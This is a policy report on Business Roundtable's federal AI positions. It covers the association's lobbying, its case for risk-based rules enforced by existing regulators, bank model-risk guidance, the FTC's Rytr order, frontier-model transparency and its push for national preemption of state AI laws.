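# Business Roundtable's recommendations on federal AI policy and its case for one national framework

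## Business Roundtable and its AI policy documents

Business Roundtable is an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies. Founded in 1972, it lobbies Congress and the executive branch on taxes, trade, immigration, energy and most other issues that affect big companies. It says its members' companies support one in four American jobs and almost a quarter of US gross domestic product.

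Business Roundtable took up artificial intelligence in 2019, in a report on innovation policy, and issued a full set of AI positions in January 2022. Since then it has asked for rules that fit the risk of each use, enforcement by the agencies that already oversee each industry, and voluntary standards. Since 2025 it has also asked for federal law to override state AI laws, a much more contested request.

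### Membership and leadership

Business Roundtable's members are chief executives, who develop policy through committees, each chaired by one of them. Adena Friedman, who runs the stock exchange company Nasdaq, chairs the Technology Committee, according to Business Roundtable's announcement of its 2026 leadership. Business Roundtable's *Technology* page lists AI, data privacy and cybersecurity among the issues the committee covers. Chuck Robbins of Cisco, the network equipment maker, has chaired the association since January 2024.

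Joshua Bolten, the association's chief executive, leads the Washington staff that does its daily work. Business Roundtable hired Amy Shuart, vice president for technology and innovation, in June 2023 to lead its policy and advocacy on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. She came from Onfido, a company that uses AI to check people's identities online, and before that spent more than a decade on the staff of the House Ways and Means Committee, according to Business Roundtable's *Amy Shuart* page.

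### How it lobbies, and what it spends

Business Roundtable spent $37.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the fourth-highest total according to Legis1, a service that tracks federal disclosure filings. The US Chamber of Commerce spent the most, at $71.2 million, and Meta ranked just behind Business Roundtable, at $30.0 million. Business Roundtable had 24 in-house lobbyists and retained 17 outside firms.

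The filings don't show how much of this went to AI, because each filer reports one quarterly total without breaking it down by subject. AI's share was probably small in 2025. Legis1 found that tax policy dominated the association's lobbying in the first quarter of that year. Business Roundtable pressed for that year's tax and budget legislation in eleven of the 2025 entries listed on its *All Statements* page, and none has AI in its title. Some of the money for outside firms was for work unrelated to AI. Cassidy & Associates (2026) reported $20,000 from Business Roundtable in the first quarter of 2026 for work on transport and on permits for energy and infrastructure projects.

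AI does have a place in the association's own filings. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, which Elizabeth Dougherty signed on July 20, covers fourteen issue areas, and AI comes up in two of them. Under science and technology, the association reported lobbying on four AI matters:

- the Trump administration's AI Action Plan
- Executive Order 14365
- the National Policy Framework for AI
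- Executive Order 14409

Under labor issues, Business Roundtable reported lobbying on AI's effects on the workforce. Twelve people lobbied on the science and technology items, including Bolten, Shuart and Stefani Jones, who was a senior adviser at the federal cybersecurity agency until January 2025. They contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury.

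Most of Business Roundtable's publicly documented lobbying is written. It sends a long letter when an agency issues a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments before the agency makes policy, and puts out a short statement when a president signs an order on AI. It also meets with legislative staff. In July 2023 it briefed the staff of Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, who led a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection, on how member companies were using the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a follow-up letter, Business Roundtable (2023) praised the framework, asked that other federal guidance stay consistent with it, and enclosed its own AI documents.

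The association has also sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over a ban on noncompete agreements and the Securities and Exchange Commission over rules on shareholder voting advice. Its public lists of statements and press releases show no lawsuit over AI.

### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

AI law distinguishes the developer, the company that builds an AI system, from the deployer, which puts it to use. One company can be both. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers is a deployer, and if it trains its own model to catch fraud, it is a developer too.

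Most Business Roundtable members are primarily deployers of AI, as the 2026 board illustrates. Its 26 company heads include Lisa Su of AMD, which sells chips that train and run AI models, and Robbins of Cisco, which sells the equipment that connects those chips. Home Depot, FedEx, Hilton and the drugmaker Eli Lilly, which are mainly AI customers, also have seats. No one on the board runs a company best known for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The board is only part of the membership, though, and Business Roundtable (2023) has described its members' companies as among the world's largest developers and users of AI.

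These groups have reasons to want different rules. Suppose a retailer buys software to screen job applicants, and it unfairly rejects older people. The retailer could not see how the developer trained and tested the product, so it would like a law that makes developers disclose their test results and answer for defects. The developer would prefer a law that puts the duties on whoever uses the software, because it could not see what the retailer did with it. A rule that regulates uses of AI and not the technology itself moves much of the burden to the deployer (here, the retailer) in practice, even though it sounds neutral.

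One of Business Roundtable's requests would help AI buyers, and another would mainly help companies that build AI tools. In its October 2025 comments to the White House, it asked the government to encourage transparency requirements for frontier models, which would apply to a handful of developers and inform everyone who buys from them. In the same letter, it asked the FTC to modify or drop its ruling against Rytr, a company whose writing tool had legitimate uses but could also produce fake online reviews. The association objected that the FTC's theory could make toolmakers liable for frauds they neither intended nor knew about.

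On who should be responsible when a system does harm, the association asked for enforcement that respects "distinct roles" along the supply chain and left regulators to define those roles. It would probably struggle to be more specific because it represents both buyers and sellers.

### Preemption and sectoral regulators

Developers and deployers agree most easily on state law, since both sell across state lines. Federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Preemption takes two forms, and much of the argument in Washington is about which one Congress should choose.

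The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a sectoral regulator, an agency that oversees one industry or field, and it already reviews X-ray-reading software as a medical device. If Congress required the makers of this software to publish its error rates, and California also required a yearly test for racial bias, the type of federal preemption would determine whether California's requirement stood. Under floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum, so California's stricter law would stand. Under ceiling preemption, the federal law bars states from requiring more than it does, so California's test would be void. The FDA would continue to review the software in either case.

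A floor would do little to help a company that dislikes what Business Roundtable calls the patchwork, meaning differing state laws on the same subject, because the company would still have to track every state that set stricter rules. Businesses that want one national rule therefore generally want a ceiling, while states that want to keep their own protections want a floor or no preemption at all. The dispute was ongoing in late November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described a technology trade association arguing for a single set of rules while Congress weighed a floor.

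Actual bills can be narrower than either label suggests. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Because that wording covers only development, a state law about how employers use AI in hiring would seem to survive. A deployer such as Hilton would therefore gain much less from the bar than a developer would.

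### The 2022 Roadmap

On January 26, 2022, Business Roundtable (2022) released two ten-point documents that are easy to confuse. The Roadmap for Responsible Artificial Intelligence advises companies, while the Policy Recommendations make requests of government.

Business Roundtable had long advised governments, but telling companies how to adopt AI was new for it, according to Meyer and Murray (2022), in *Why the Business Roundtable just released new guidelines for ‘responsible’ A.I*. Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, led the work. The chief executives began discussing it in July 2021, and 61 of them, from 18 industries, took a direct part, according to Kahn (2022), in *CEOs of America’s biggest companies detail how to achieve ‘responsible A.I.’* The association also surveyed and held workshops for the rest of its membership, which then totaled more than 230 companies.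 Sweet called the result a consensus and told Alan Murray of *Fortune* that, as far as she knew, no company had objected.

Business Roundtable groups the Roadmap's ten principles under three headings: trusted and inclusive; effective, safe and secure; and accountable governance. The Roadmap advises companies to put diverse teams to work on AI, reduce unfair bias, make systems as transparent and explainable as they can, train their workers, and fit AI into their existing governance structures. Some of its guidance is specific, such as always telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also advises companies to explain, as far as possible, how a system reached its output, but Kahn noted that it does not specify a technique for doing so.

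The guidelines are voluntary. Meyer and Murray observed that the association has no enforcement tools and that the guidelines would almost certainly not make every company behave responsibly, though Murray still thought it good that chief executives were facing these questions before using AI at scale. A year later, Business Roundtable's *New Report* (2023) described how ten member companies were putting the principles into practice. Because the association picked these examples from its own membership, they can show that the principles are workable at some companies, but not how many other members apply them.

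Business Roundtable has also used the Roadmap in lobbying. It enclosed the Roadmap and the ten case studies with its July 2023 letter to Hickenlooper and Blackburn, and pointed out how closely the principles matched NIST's voluntary framework. If companies already manage AI risk voluntarily, Congress has less reason to require it. The advice to companies therefore also serves as evidence for the requests to government, and the thinness of the evidence matters more in lobbying than in a guide for executives.

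### The requests to government

The other January 2022 document is the start of the policy record. In it Business Roundtable (2022) urged the government to tailor rules to specific uses of AI and to look for gaps in existing law before writing new law. The main documents since then, most of them comments to agencies, run as follows:

- January 26, 2022: the Policy Recommendations, addressed to the Biden administration, Congress and regulators.
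- 2023: comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.
- July 7, 2023: Business Roundtable (2023), comments on national AI priorities to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).
- October 30, 2023: a statement on President Biden's executive order on AI.
- June 3, 2024: comments on NIST's draft plan for global AI standards.
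- 2024 or early 2025: three white papers, on AI risk, on American leadership, and on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video that AI has made.
- March 2025: comments on the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration was then preparing.
- October 2025: comments to OSTP on federal rules that hold back AI, with the call for broad preemption.
- March 20, 2026: a statement on the Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework.
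- June 2, 2026: a statement on an executive order about AI and cybersecurity.

The white papers most likely date from 2024, which would make them advice to the Biden administration. Business Roundtable's announcement of them is undated, but in it the association urged policymakers to write the US AI Safety Institute into law and fund it. The Commerce Department set up that institute around the start of 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

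Two later publications are only loosely related to federal AI policy. In an energy agenda, "Powering the AI Economy", Business Roundtable called for faster permits and more transmission lines to supply data centers. On August 18, 2026, it released a set of cybersecurity resources "for the AI era", the most recent AI item on its *All Press Releases* page.

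## Risk-based rules, existing regulators and voluntary standards

Business Roundtable has asked officials under both the Biden and second Trump administrations to follow the same steps before regulating AI. They should first look for gaps in existing law. Where existing law covers a problem, the agency in charge should publish guidance on how that law applies to AI. Officials should write a new rule only for a gap that remains, and the rule should cover a particular high-risk use.

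A bank might use AI to decide who gets a loan. Federal law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and requires them to give reasons when they turn someone down. Under Business Roundtable's approach, Congress would not need to pass an AI lending law. The bank's regulator would explain what counts as an adequate reason when a model made the decision, and would propose a new rule only if it found a harm that lending law did not cover.

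### How the approach developed

The steps date from the January 2022 Policy Recommendations, in which Business Roundtable also asked officials to compare AI with whatever it would replace. That comparison can change how officials judge a system, because a hiring model with some bias may still screen applicants more fairly than the managers it replaced.

In its July 2023 letter to OSTP, Business Roundtable wanted in-depth reviews and stricter internal controls for higher-risk applications, and it warned against over-regulating uses that have no significant effect on individuals. Under this risk-based approach, a company's duties grow with the harm that a particular use of AI could do.

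In its summary of the later white papers, *Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, Business Roundtable urged policymakers to work with industry and other stakeholders to define high-risk uses, and to avoid labeling whole sectors or categories of AI as risky. A law that treated all hiring software as high-risk would go against this advice, since it would cover a program that schedules interviews as well as one that rejects applicants. The objection to such broad labels is fair, but classifying uses one by one takes longer and gives companies more chances to argue that their own product belongs in a lower category.

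### The eight criteria of October 2025

In September 2025 OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The association's answer, Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, includes eight criteria for AI rules. It asked officials to revise or remove any rule that did not meet them:

- Context-specific: the rule governs a defined use, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the underlying model or algorithm alone.
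- Risk-based: it deals with "real-world, demonstrable risks" in identified high-risk uses.
- Adaptive: it sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open, so that it does not go out of date with the technology.
- Clear: each company in the supply chain can tell which duties are its own.
- Proportional: enforcement is in keeping with the offense and concentrates on bad actors.
- Universal: it applies to companies of every size.
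- Coherent: it does not repeat what a sectoral regulator already requires.
- Consistent: where appropriate, it matches other rules within the same industry and in other industries.

Some of these criteria are in tension. A rule tailored to X-ray software won't much resemble one tailored to loans, so regulators can't fully fit rules to context and also keep them consistent. Business Roundtable's request for transparency from frontier developers also fits poorly with the first criterion, since it would apply to models regardless of their use.

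The universal criterion is the one most clearly in members' own interest. They run large companies, and an exemption for small ones would leave them with costs that smaller rivals escape. Business Roundtable argued that exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" for growing firms, and that a rule that needs an exemption is probably too burdensome for everyone. The first argument has some merit. The second is weaker, because even a good rule can impose a fixed cost that a large bank would barely notice but that is serious for a small one.

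### From unfair bias to demonstrable risk

Business Roundtable has recommended much the same steps since 2022, but the risks it describes have changed. In the 2023 letter, it discussed unfair bias at length. It said companies should adopt safeguards where AI could seriously affect someone's life, and it repeated the Roadmap's advice on explaining outputs and identifying chatbots. In the October 2025 letter, it did not mention bias, and most of its discussion of transparency concerned frontier models.

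In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, Business Roundtable wrote that large government datasets were valuable for research, testing, "reducing bias" and producing better models. In October it reused much of that sentence but left out the words about bias.

Much of the difference comes from OSTP's questions, which were about civil rights and underserved communities in 2023 and about rules to remove in 2025. The questions don't fully explain the edited sentence, though, and Business Roundtable may also have chosen words that the Trump administration would like.

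Business Roundtable's newer wording puts more of the burden of proof on those who want new rules. In 2023 it accepted that a use with the "potential for societal harm" could justify regulation. By March 2025 it wanted rules confined to "evidence-based, real-world threats rather than conjectural harm", and in October it asked that they address demonstrable risks.

### NIST's voluntary framework

Business Roundtable prefers voluntary standards where it sees no need for a new rule, and it most often cites the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

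Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will need emergency care. The hospital governs the risk by deciding who must approve the software and who answers for it afterward. It maps the risk by writing down what the software is for, which patients it affects and how it could fail. It measures the risk by testing the software, for instance by checking whether it misses more emergencies among older patients. It manages the risk by fixing any problems, limiting the software's use or dropping it, and by monitoring the software once it is in use. NIST leaves the hospital to decide how many missed emergencies are too many.

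Business Roundtable argued in 2023 for keeping such measures flexible, mainly because no single method suits every company and use, and because guidance can keep up with the technology more easily than law can. It wants other federal guidance to match the framework so that a company that has organized its controls around NIST's four functions doesn't have to rearrange them for each agency.

Business Roundtable had also asked for versions of the framework adapted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In its October 2025 letter, Business Roundtable praised the framework and said it might need refining over time, but did not comment on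 the proposed cuts. In 2023 it had described the framework's core values as "voluntary, risk-based and rights-preserving", but the 2025 letter no longer used the term "rights-preserving".

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banking is a good test of the approach because regulators already inspect banks regularly. Banks use models to score borrowers, spot fraud and estimate losses, and a bad model can cost them a great deal of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The agencies expected a bank to keep a list of its models, document how each one worked, have people independent of the developers test it, and compare its predictions with what happened.

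That works for a credit score, because the bank eventually learns who repaid. It is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. There may be no single right answer to check a chatbot's reply against, and the vendor may keep its code and training data secret. It is harder still to apply to agentic AI, which takes actions such as moving money, because the bank has to check what the system does as well as what it writes.

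In October 2025, Business Roundtable asked the Federal Reserve to clarify that SR 11-7 did not apply to either kind. It also asked financial regulators to exempt AI-written call transcripts and summaries from their records requests, citing the work of retaining them.

On April 17, 2026, the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, the sort of size distinction that Business Roundtable's universal criterion discourages. They said they would not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, though they could still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

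Business Roundtable therefore got what it wanted on SR 11-7, but its letter was probably one of several influences. The agencies cited 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback.

General expectations for risk management still apply to banks' use of generative AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out. But those expectations don't specify how a bank should test a chatbot, and explaining that is the second step of Business Roundtable's procedure. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

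By June, bank regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

On November 4 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners review generative and agentic AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because President Trump signed an order in September replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Examiners may rate a use by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated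 model that only helps staff write drafts. This approach is very close to what Business Roundtable means by "context-specific."

The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks will probably study it anyway, since it lists what an examiner might ask about. One of its sixteen components extends model-risk management to super intelligence systems, so some of what the agencies removed in April has returned as an option.

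It also adds to the number of schemes a bank may have to follow. The OCC grouped the components under six pillars, including purpose, control and resilience, instead of NIST's four functions. State bank supervisors have a separate set of questions and risk tiers, which their umbrella group published in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), although the OCC oversees several of the largest.

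### The Rytr order

Many uses of AI have no industry-specific regulator. For those, the main federal agency that can step in is often the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries.

The FTC used that power in September 2024 against Rytr, which sold a set of AI writing tools, including one that produced testimonials and reviews. The FTC argued in its complaint that this tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews, Broadband Breakfast reported. Rytr settled, and the consent order banned it from offering AI services likely to help people write false or misleading reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

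The order bound only Rytr, but Business Roundtable wanted it changed or dropped because of the broader theory behind it, that toolmakers can be liable for how others use their tools. This objection is stronger for a general writing assistant, which has many honest uses, than for a feature that writes customer reviews for people who may never have bought the item, which has far fewer. The FTC had aimed its complaint at the review feature.

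The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025. It found that the facts in its complaint did not show a violation of the law, and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Business Roundtable's position on this issue already had support in the government. The AI Action Plan had directed the FTC in July to review its past orders, and Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chair, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024.

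The FTC can still pursue people who use AI to deceive, but it gave up one way of pursuing the companies that make the tools. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concluded that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) similarly interpreted the decision as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what customers might do. Both readings are close to Business Roundtable's idea of "demonstrable risks".

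### Medical devices and sandboxes

Business Roundtable asked the FDA for more flexibility in regulating AI that changes after approval. The maker of X-ray software, for example, may want to retrain it on new images every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker tells the FDA in advance what it will change and how it will test the result, and then does not have to apply again for each update. Business Roundtable said the FDA's guidance wrongly barred these plans from certain types of application.

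A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company may test a product under modified or waived rules. Business Roundtable has recommended sandboxes since 2022. In October 2025, it proposed that companies apply for waivers and that the agency responsible for each rule decide whether to grant them. Agencies would coordinate and use what they learned to improve their rules. RAND, a research organization, wrote up a discussion in which participants also proposed sandboxes, along with sector-specific regulation.

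Business Roundtable wants a clear path from the sandbox to full compliance when a trial ends, to ensure that new tools "can remain in use over the long term". This is difficult because some tools will presumably fail, and a sandbox is a real test only if the agency can then take them off the market.

### Objections and replies

Companies can ignore voluntary standards, and following them may not commit a company to much. Forrester's *Navigating The Business Roundtable’s Roadmap For Responsible AI* called the Roadmap's principle on unfair bias "too vague or incomplete to be useful", and counted more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness. Two banks could both follow the principle and treat the same applicant differently. Business Roundtable partly conceded the point in 2023, when it asked the government to issue guidance on proxy bias before imposing any requirement. Proxy bias occurs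 when neutral-looking data, such as a zip code, stands in for race.

Its defenders can reply that companies know their own systems best. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* supports this, finding that companies developing and deploying AI are closest to where the risks originate. That is a good reason to have companies manage risk, but a weaker reason to leave them unchecked, since they also have to pay for any problems they find.

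Relying on existing regulators works only if they can act, and banking is about the most favorable case for this approach. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new AI rules. Some officials are less confident. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objected to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks and warned that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

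Existing oversight looks weaker outside banking. The FTC normally has five commissioners but had only two when it dropped the Rytr order, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Business Roundtable has asked Washington to rely on existing agencies while also asking the Federal Reserve and the FTC to do less. Each request is defensible alone, but together they leave less of the oversight that is supposed to make new law unnecessary.

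The demand for demonstrable risk is harder to judge, because Business Roundtable has not defined what would demonstrate a risk. If many banks let similar AI agents move money, the agents might all make the same mistake at once. The technology is too new for any bank to point to past losses of that kind. Regulators could act in time if laboratory tests and near misses count as evidence, but not if they must wait for actual losses. The OCC already lets its examiners consider potential consequences, which seems the more sensible test for a bank.

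Business Roundtable replies that premature or duplicate rules are costly too, and some evidence supports this. The OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models stayed in force until April 2026, by which time the technology had changed a great deal. In 2025 the OCC also had to tell community banks that its model-risk guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which some small banks had presumably been paying to do.

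These examples show that unnecessary rules exist and can last for decades, but not that such rules cost more than the harm they prevent. Business Roundtable estimated neither amount in its October 2025 letter. It did acknowledge that when guidance is missing, companies spend time and money working out whether they are breaking the law. Banks have been in roughly that position with agentic AI since April, when the agencies left them to sort out many of their concerns themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. American Banker also cited a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because few companies used generative AI in 2021. Still, if regulators leave these questions open, judges will end up answering some of them.

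## Federal support for AI, frontier models and foreign competition

Business Roundtable wants federal agencies to use restraint in regulating AI, but it also wants the government to supply much of what companies need to build and use AI. It has asked for computing power, public data, research money, worker training, faster permits and more electricity, often citing foreign competition.

### Computing power, data and skills

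Few universities can afford the computing power that advanced AI research takes. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a federal pilot program, gives researchers and educators access to computers, data and training. In its white paper on American leadership, Business Roundtable urged policymakers to write NAIRR into law and fund it. In 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to authorize NAIRR, according to SIIA, a software industry association, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended. In its *Response to the Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, sent after October 2025, Business Roundtable still looked forward to NAIRR becoming "a standing resource for the nation".

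Business Roundtable argues that shared computing lets new companies and researchers into a field that is expensive to enter. Its members would probably benefit too, since some sell computing and many hire people who learn their skills on shared systems.

Business Roundtable also wants agencies to publish more of their data. In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, it complained that agencies did not make this a priority. By October, it said that they typically lacked the resources. It gave the example of data on water and the environment, which several agencies hold under inconsistent access rules.

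Business Roundtable wants steady federal funding for research, especially basic science, and more joint work between companies and government laboratories. It has suggested that the government steer AI research toward neglected subjects such as cybersecurity. None of these letters includes a spending figure.

Business Roundtable's requests on training have become narrower. In July 2023, it called for AI lessons from early education onward, apprenticeships and retraining, and advised employers to identify which tasks AI would "augment, change or eliminate" (Business Roundtable, 2023). In March 2025, it asked for a workforce system that supports employers' changing needs, and did not discuss job losses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in its own submission that month. It asked the White House to monitor how AI was changing the economy, according to a comparison of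 the submissions by Just Security, a law and policy publication.

### Permits and electricity

Business Roundtable is most specific about permits. Major projects that need federal approval may require an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the project's effects. In October 2025 the association said the median time to complete one was about 26 months, down from nearly four years in 2018. Many data centers are on private land and don't need a statement, so the delay probably matters more for the power lines and pipelines that serve them.

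In its later letter on science policy, Business Roundtable asked for deadlines on permit decisions, a single contact for each project, and a process for federal, state and local authorities to recognize one another's approvals. When it announced a separate report on permitting, it proposed giving opponents no more than 150 days to sue and limiting court orders that block construction once an agency has followed the required procedure. Those changes would make projects more predictable, but people living nearby would have less time to challenge a poor review.

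Business Roundtable was already pressing for permitting reform in 2023, and AI has given it another argument for that reform. Its *Ready. Set. Let's Build* announced a seven-figure advertising campaign covering transport, energy and technology, and reported that more than 650 major projects were stuck in the federal permitting process.

Business Roundtable's *Powering the AI Economy* offers 26 recommendations on energy, in four broad groups:

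- faster permits for power plants and transmission lines
- an "all-of-the-above" approach that uses every domestic source of energy
- AI infrastructure that makes the power supply more reliable and helps local economies
- better regulation, supply chains, financing and coordination between governments

The second group lets the association avoid choosing between gas, nuclear and renewable power. Deciding who pays is harder. Data centers add to demand, and households may face higher bills if supply does not keep up. Business Roundtable promised both AI growth and affordable energy. It said in its announcement that new data showed its members' projects were helping with affordability, but the announcement did not identify the data.

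Business Roundtable's claim that the power supply limits AI has better support. Liza Reed of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told a Senate hearing that a shortage of grid capacity was "the primary barrier" to deploying AI quickly and cheaply, according to The Real Estate Roundtable's *Policymakers Continue Focus on Grid Reliability, Electricity Affordability*. Anthropic, which has a stake in the issue because it needs electricity itself, reported that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power capacity in one year, against several dozen in the United States. The gap is very large, though the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage in AI because most of the new capacity serves other users and solar and wind plants run below capacity much of the time.

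### The US AI Safety Institute

The white paper also recommended writing the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was a part of NIST that developed tests and guidelines for advanced AI. In October 2024 ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an AI policy group, urged the House and Senate to agree on a final version of two bipartisan bills that would have given the institute a basis in law. Neither bill passed in that Congress, so the Commerce Department remained free to change or close the institute.

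Business Roundtable did not mention the institute in its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan. According to Just Security, Anthropic wanted to keep the institute intact and give it legal authority, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to keep it but change its focus.

Another Business Roundtable letter to the Trump administration suggests that the omission was not a retreat. In these comments on a federal AI research plan, which were online by May 30, 2025, the group asked officials to "support and maintain" existing partnerships, and named both NAIRR and the institute. It said the institute's work would "help accelerate trustworthy AI innovation".

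The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few days later. The center stayed within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but put more emphasis on national security and assessing foreign systems. Business Roundtable used neither name in its October 2025 letter.

### Transparency for frontier models

In October 2025, Business Roundtable asked the government to encourage transparency requirements, including "model cards, evaluation disclosures, and safety and security frameworks". A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and how it performed. Evaluation disclosures report the results of tests, such as tests of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. A safety and security framework describes how a developer will look for dangerous abilities in a model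 and what it will do if it finds them.

A bank choosing between two models could use these documents to compare them if the developers ran similar tests. Business Roundtable pointed out that many developers already publish such material. A requirement would therefore place little extra burden on those developers, and would matter most for a company that published less or decided to stop publishing.

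The request is ambiguous, since to "encourage" a requirement could mean passing a law or asking companies to act voluntarily. Business Roundtable did not ask for outside checks on developers' disclosures. It also cited California's SB 53, which also requires transparency from frontier developers, as an example of the state laws it objected to.

Google had raised a different concern in March 2025, when it opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets or details of a model's design. It warned that they could give malicious actors "a roadmap" around the model's safeguards, according to Just Security. This is a serious objection to publishing technical details, but a weaker one to publishing a model card, which can report that a model failed a test without explaining how to exploit the failure.

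### The 2023 and 2026 executive orders

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to share test results with the government. The Washington Times (2023) reported that technology companies and free-market advocates criticized the order as a threat to innovation. It also directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking AI-made content, according to Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

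Business Roundtable responded politely to the order but neither endorsed nor opposed it. In a statement from Joshua Bolten, Business Roundtable (2023) said it appreciated the administration's "focus on this important issue" and asked policymakers to work closely with business. The following February, Business Roundtable (2024) urged NIST to take the time it needed despite the order's ambitious deadlines, and to explain how the new work related to its existing work.

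Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is mainly about cybersecurity. It puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

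Business Roundtable welcomed this order as "an important step forward". Bolten's statement mentioned financial, communications and power systems, which some member companies run. Such companies could benefit directly, because a bank or utility that became a trusted partner could use a new model to find its own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. (Business Roundtable has since appointed Kristen Silverberg to succeed Bolten, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Congratulates Josh Bolten and Kristen Silverberg, Business Roundtable* (2026).)

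The warmer response fits Business Roundtable's preference for voluntary measures. But Ropes & Gray warned that companies might come to feel obliged to take part, and that the NSA's criteria would be secret and set without public comment. The association usually insists on public comment, but its statement did not raise the issue.

Business Roundtable asked the administration to work with "a broad range of industry stakeholders", which may have been a request not to leave AI policy to the developers. Around the start of October, six leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House (Nolan, 2026, *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*). In November, JPMorgan, GM and Pfizer were among companies arguing that businesses that use AI need power over policy too (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*).

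### Competition with China

Business Roundtable regularly warns that the United States could lose its lead in AI, but its main AI documents do not say to whom. They use these terms instead:

- July 2023 comments to OSTP: "malicious actors"
- March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan: "adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes"
- October 2025 comments to OSTP: "other countries"
- announcement of the energy agenda: "global competitors"
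- later letter on science policy: "adversaries"

None of these documents names China, but other lobbyists have done so. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), a Chamber official responding to Biden's order described "stiff competition from China". Just Security found concern about China in nearly every AI Action Plan submission it compared.

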